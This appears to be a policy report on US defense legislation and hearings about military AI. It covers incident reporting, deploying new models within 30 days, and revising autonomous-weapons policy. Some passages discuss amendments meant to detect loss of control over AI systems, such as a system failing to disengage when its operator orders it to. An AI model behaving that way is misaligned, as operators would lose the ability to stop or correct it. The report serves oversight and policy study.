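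McCormick, a Georgia Republican, asked about private investment, which the comparison of government spending left out. Wang agreed that American companies were investing an "incredible sum" but argued that military uses needed their own funding. Slotkin later said China was investing "at least 3 times, and in some cases 10 times" the American amount. By dropping the percentages, she turned Khanna's claim about shares into a much stronger one about dollars. None of the witnesses corrected her.

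### What reached the defense act for fiscal 2024

The hearing came too late to shape either committee's draft of the fiscal 2024 NDAA. The cyber panel had passed its mark on June 13, and the full House committee took up amendments on June 21. The Senate committee's version advanced on July 11 (Kaushik, Alexander and Titus, 2023, *FY24 NDAA AI Tracker*). The hearing could still have influenced the later negotiations, but the main ideas about responsible AI were already in the House text.

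Gallagher's press release on his panel's mark, which WisPolitics published, listed a reorganization of the Pentagon's research and engineering office first. He then offered an amendment in the full committee to make the Defense Innovation Unit permanent by law and have its director report directly to the secretary of defense. The unit brings commercial technology into the military, and Wang praised it at the hearing for buying quickly.

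The strongest AI safeguard came from Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat who was not on the panel. Her amendment is in the House Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc #1* (2023), a package named for the panel because of its subject matter. The CDAO would have to develop a way to judge whether an AI system was "functioning responsibly", fix any system that wasn't, and stop using it if the fix failed. The process had to start within 120 days of enactment and be fully in place within a year. This was close to what Mahmoudian recommended a month later. But the amendment let the Pentagon write the criteria, so a lenient definition of "responsibly" could make the requirement easy to meet.

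The committee approved Jacobs's amendment, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *Lawmakers Seek Oversight Process for Military AI*. The amendment appears to be the closest House forerunner of section 1544 of the final act, which covers the Pentagon's plans and strategies for AI. Jacobs added it after the panel had finished its mark, so the panel does not deserve credit for it.

Members of the panel had more direct success with smaller amendments in the same package. An amendment by Kim required the secretary of defense to brief Congress within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, and it became section 251 of the act. The section ensures that Congress is told if the policy on autonomous weapons is loosened, but gives it no power to block the change. Kim also sponsored directive report language on the legal implications of lethal autonomy, a subject the July hearing barely touched.

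Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, proposed raising the yearly limit on the Pentagon AI chief's special purchasing authority from $75 million to $125 million and extending the authority to 2029. The committee's list described this proposal as "Technical Corrections". Fallon proposed a trial of AI for planning aerial refueling. Jeff Jackson, a North Carolina Democrat who was not on the panel, asked for a report on adversaries' AI capabilities. That report might have given members more reliable information than Wang's percentages.

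President Biden signed the act on December 22, 2023, after a formal conference between the chambers, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2024 AI Provisions*. Axios' *What you need to know about AI in the NDAA* (2023) highlighted three AI provisions in the final text. One created a bug bounty program to reward people for finding flaws in AI models the military might use. Another set up a prize competition for tools that detect and watermark AI-generated content, and the third established a governing council for the CDAO. None of them was in the June package. The *FY2024 NDAA Emerging Technology Provisions Tracker* from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, lists the prize competition among the proposals Congress was considering before the conference. Wang's proposal to test every AI system before the Pentagon buys it was not among the provisions Axios highlighted, and members took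 up testing again in the bill for fiscal 2027.

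## The defense bill for 2027: incident reports, fast deployment and autonomous weapons

Under Bacon, the cyber panel has concentrated on moving new technology from trials into military units. Khanna has supported that while paying more attention to conflicts of interest and control over AI systems. In 2026 he proposed a report on how the Pentagon asks its workforce about the AI tools it provides.

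The panel's mark for fiscal 2026, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 3838—Streamlining Procurement for Effective Execution and Delivery*, had fairly modest AI sections. One added AI to the Pentagon's yearly cybersecurity training. Another required a bill of materials, or list of components, for AI software. The mark also proposed trials of AI for maintaining ground vehicles and allowed up to 12 projects using generative AI.

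The final act went much further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The training requirement became section 1515. Section 1512 is the closest match for the bill of materials. It requires a security policy for all the department's AI, covering threats such as corrupted training data. Congress also banned the Pentagon from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with some exceptions, and ordered a team to write department-wide standards for assessing AI models. Neither provision was in the summary of the panel's mark. The Research Service's summary does not include the vehicle trials or the 12 projects, but it is selective, so they may be elsewhere in the act.

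The panel had more success with a program to match new technology with military buyers, which became section 1833. That fits Bacon's complaint about pilot programs that lead nowhere. But the 2026 mark was a poor guide to the final law on AI, and the 2027 mark may be one too.

### The May 2026 posture hearing

The panel questioned the Pentagon's technology leaders on May 14, 2026. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, testified with Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, and Owen West, who had run the Defense Innovation Unit for seven weeks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had put Stanley's and West's offices under Michael.

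The officials described very fast adoption. In Rev's transcript, *Military Innovation Hearing*, Michael said that 1.4 million of the department's three million people had used GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI models, within five months. They had built 100,000 agents, which are AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Only 80,000 had used AI before the platform opened. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, gave lower figures of 1.2 million users and 60,000 agents, probably from an earlier date. He also wrote that more than 30,000 people, or about one user in 40, had received training.

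The Maven Smart System is command software that grew out of Project Maven. Stanley said that it and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. That is about 340 targets a day. He testified that work that once took days now took seconds. His written statement also said that coordinating targeting in the region now took hours instead of weeks. These figures may describe different steps, but no member asked which ones, or how often the system's suggestions were wrong.

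Jacobs, who joined the hearing as a guest, asked why the department had no equivalent of Directive 3000.09 for AI like Maven. She noted that the directive calls for appropriate human judgment and requires rigorous testing of weapons and a senior review of autonomous ones that operate without human supervision. But it covers individual weapon systems, while Maven works earlier in the process, helping people find and sort possible targets.

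Stanley replied that rules on lethal force were older than military AI and already robust, and that his office viewed AI "as any other technology". This is a fair answer about legal responsibility, but it does not explain how a commander should judge a recommendation from software whose reasoning may be hard to check. Michael said he was not involved in any change to the directive but would not promise that it would stay the same. On civilian harm, Stanley first said it was not his organization's responsibility, then said that his staff considered the risk "every day".

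Khanna asked Michael about his former stock in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had a $200 million Pentagon contract. Michael said he had sold the stock for about five times its earlier value. He testified that the previous CDAO had signed the contract before that office reported to him, and that he had recused himself from all xAI matters until he sold the stock. Khanna asked whether the recusal was public. Michael said he had arranged it with the department's ethics office, and Khanna said he was satisfied.

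Eugene Vindman, a Virginia Democrat, quoted an article by the retired general David Petraeus complaining that the military was buying drones without a joint doctrine for autonomous forces. West agreed that the military needed one and said work was under way. He added that the department's request of roughly $54 billion for autonomous systems included money for doctrine and training.

Nobody mentioned the AI company Anthropic. It had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2 to 1 in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

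Michael came near the subject when he said the department had signed agreements with "virtually all" leading American AI companies to put their technology on classified systems. No member asked which companies were missing or whether the agreements limited how the military could use the models, though the panel covers AI policy.

Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, described a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon. This hearing showed little sign of them, and Bacon closed it by telling the officials they had bipartisan support.

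### Section 1501: reporting AI incidents

*H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* is the House Armed Services Committee's mark. Section 1501 would require the secretary of defense to create a single program for reporting and fixing problems with the department's AI, from development through use in the field.

An event counts as an incident if an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits, or seriously weakens a mission in realistic conditions. Near misses also count if the system's behavior could foreseeably have caused significant harm. The program also covers vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that someone could exploit or that could make a system behave in unintended ways.

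The secretary would choose an official to receive the reports and sort them into three levels.

| Level of response | What section 1501 requires |
|---|---|
| Department-wide | A coordinated response, a written corrective plan, and proof that any fixes in the plan are in place before use continues |
| Program | A coordinated response, as the secretary considers appropriate |
| Local | Nothing specific |

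For example, an AI tool analyzing drone video might label a water truck as a missile launcher and recommend it as a target. If an analyst recognizes the truck and rejects the recommendation, no one is hurt, but the event is still an incident because a busier analyst could have approved the strike.

The analyst reports the fault, and so does an engineer at the company that built the tool, because the protections cover contractors and subcontractors as well as troops and civilian employees. The Pentagon could not punish either of them for a good-faith report alone. It could still penalize the company for the fault itself, which gives contractors some reason to keep quiet.

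The official then finds that several commands use the same tool and chooses a department-wide response. The developers write a plan to retrain the tool on pictures of civilian trucks, and the department has to confirm that the fix is in place before it keeps using the tool. If the official chose a program-level response instead, the law would not require a written plan. In a local response, the unit might just warn its analysts.

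The choice of level is therefore the most important decision in the section, and the text contains no criteria for it. In wartime, an official under pressure to keep a popular system running would have a strong incentive to choose a lower level. The secretary would also decide what counts as "prompt" reporting. The department must validate the corrective plan's fixes, "if any", so a plan without fixes could pass.

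Congress would get yearly reports from 2027 through 2031, with the number of incidents at each level and a summary of trends. The reports would be unclassified but could have a classified annex. Members could then notice if officials almost never chose the department-wide level.

Several members offered amendments to make the program more specific. Khanna wanted to add cases where an AI system "raises concerns regarding system control and autonomy". In 2023, no witness had explained to him how the military would notice it was losing control of a system. His amendment would at least require people to report warning signs. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, proposed the more concrete test of whether a system fails to respond when its operator orders it to disengage.

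Whitesides also wanted the yearly report to describe every incident that killed or injured a service member, but his amendment would not require the same detail about civilian deaths. In the example, if the analyst had approved the strike and the truck's driver had died, Congress might learn of the death only as part of a total or a trend.

### Section 1512: new models within 30 days

Section 1512 would have the CDAO build a process for putting new AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms, with the goal of making deployment possible within 30 days of a system's public release. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, had asked at the hearing about giving users several language models through one interface. Stanley agreed that no single model met every need and said work on secret and top-secret versions was continuing.

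The process would include standard technical reviews and security tests, such as deliberate attacks on a model and checks on its suppliers. Officials could reuse earlier security approvals. A registry would track each system's versions, performance and security. The CDAO would measure how long each step took and report to Congress every year through fiscal 2030.

The 30 days are a target, with no penalty for missing it, and the section sets no deadline for creating the process. The CDAO would decide which systems were worth deploying and how thoroughly to test them, as long as the process complied with existing testing rules.

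Those rules matter because section 1512 covers security much more than accuracy, and a model that resists hackers can still give bad advice. The section requires the process to fit three earlier sets of requirements, including section 1544 of the fiscal 2024 act. It does not name the model assessment standards that Congress ordered in the fiscal 2026 act, which cover performance and the Pentagon's ethical principles. Those standards would probably apply anyway under the general clause on testing, but naming them would remove the doubt.

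It is also unclear which platforms the 30-day goal would cover. The section applies to centrally managed platforms that serve many parts of the department and excludes those built for a single program or mission. GenAI.mil clearly qualifies. The Maven Smart System might too, since Stanley said every combatant command uses it. A month may be enough for a model that drafts memos, but it is much less reassuring for one that helps choose targets.

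Jacobs offered an amendment requiring common categories for the AI on these platforms, including agents. The categories would help officials match the testing to the system, but the amendment would not set different deadlines for different uses.

### Section 1513: autonomous weapons and AI that recommends targets

Section 1513 addresses the gap that Jacobs raised at the hearing. The draft text is dated May 19, five days later, and the section has the highest log number in the mark, which suggests that it was added late. Nothing shows that her questions prompted it.

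The secretary would have one year to revise Directive 3000.09 and any related policies. The revised directive would have to cover autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, as it does now, and also AI that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about force. That would include software for planning operations, developing targets and matching weapons to them, which on a plain reading covers Maven.

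The new policy would sort systems by how much autonomy they have, how people are involved and what could go wrong. Each category would have its own rules for approval and oversight. The policy would have to cover testing, training, records that make decisions traceable, and ways for operators to intervene. It would also have to include a procedure for quickly fielding systems after major changes to their software or data.

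This would expand the policy's scope, but the section sets almost no minimum standards. It doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and it doesn't preserve the senior review of autonomous weapons. The secretary could satisfy it with rules stricter or looser than today's. Some of its wording favors speed, such as the calls for "operationally responsive" approvals and "combat-effective" requirements for operator intervention. The Pentagon could keep using its current systems while it wrote the policy.

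Congress would mainly gain information. The secretary would report on progress after 180 days and brief members within 30 days of finishing. After that, reports twice a year through 2032 would show which systems the department had approved, restricted or suspended.

Jacobs proposed two additions. The first would preserve commanders' existing responsibility for the use of force and require procedures to identify who authorizes, supervises and ends it. This would make it harder to blame software for a bad strike, but it would not guarantee that the responsible commander had enough time to examine the target. The second would add training in "calibrated reliance", which means trusting an AI system only as much as its performance justifies. Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, proposed a pilot program on technology for verifying that a person had authorized a consequential action.

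### Speed against testing

Michael, Stanley and West all argued for speed. Michael said new companies should not "get stuck at qualification and testing", and West listed "testing and evaluation that delay technology delivery" among the barriers he wanted to remove. Stanley said his office had cut the time to award some contracts from years to as little as six days, though he gave the figure as 45 days in his written statement. McGuire asked how Congress could cut more red tape.

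They have a good case for office software. AI models improve so quickly that a year-long review would leave troops with outdated tools, and some people would probably turn to unapproved ones. The 30-day period also starts at public release, so a company could allow more time for tests by giving the Pentagon early access.

The case is weaker for decisions about force, where Jacobs was the main critic. Stanley told her that AI and people both make mistakes when working alone, but make better decisions together. That may be true on average, but it depends on people catching the AI's errors. At 340 targets a day, some people might approve recommendations too readily. Stanley offered no error rates that could settle the question.

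The three sections could work together. The CDAO would deploy ordinary tools quickly, the revised directive would hold targeting systems to a higher standard, and incident reports would reveal problems the tests had missed. But the mark doesn't link the 30-day goal to the new risk categories, and the Pentagon could start fast deployment up to a year before the new policy was ready. The simplest fix would be to exclude AI that influences the use of force from the 30-day goal until the policy is ready.

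The mark's directive report language also favors speed. It calls for an evaluation of Project Thunderforge, which uses AI agents to help plan military operations. The resulting report is supposed to cover the speed and quality of planning, the agents' ability to find strategies people might miss, and how to expand the project, but it is not specifically required to cover how often the agents make mistakes. A separate briefing on the Pentagon's strategy for agents has to cover security, cost and barriers to "rapid deployment".

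### From the committee to the Senate

The House Armed Services Committee put the amendments from Khanna, Whitesides, Jacobs and Jackson in a single en bloc package, so they probably faced little opposition. The package also included an amendment by Bacon to tighten the ban on DeepSeek and similar companies. Bacon's amendment would give the secretary 30 days after the act became law to issue guidance on identifying such companies and removing their AI from Pentagon systems.

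The full committee approved the bill 44 to 12 late on June 4. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) described politically charged debates that day, including one about the Iran war. The House passed the bill 216 to 212 on July 22, according to Carter's *Mike Rogers backs House NDAA as Ndaa passes 216-212* (2026). Members were voting on a $1.15 trillion bill that also renamed the Department of Defense, so the narrow margin is weak evidence of how much support the AI sections had.

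The Senate has its own version, S. 4784. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* cites it in summarizing a separate spending bill. Fiscal 2027 began on October 1 without a new NDAA. On October 6 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, published its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), addressed to the leaders of both armed services committees. The watchdog group POGO has since called the bill "almost done", but no compromise text appears to have been public by early December.

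If Congress does not finish by early January 2027, the bill will expire and the new Congress, with Democrats running the House, will have to start again. Khanna and Jacobs would be obvious sponsors for sections 1501 and 1513, which they both tried to strengthen. The 30-day goal might be harder to pass without Bacon. Even if the bill fails, the Pentagon's answers on Thunderforge and its strategy for agents are due in March 2027, when Smith will chair the committee.
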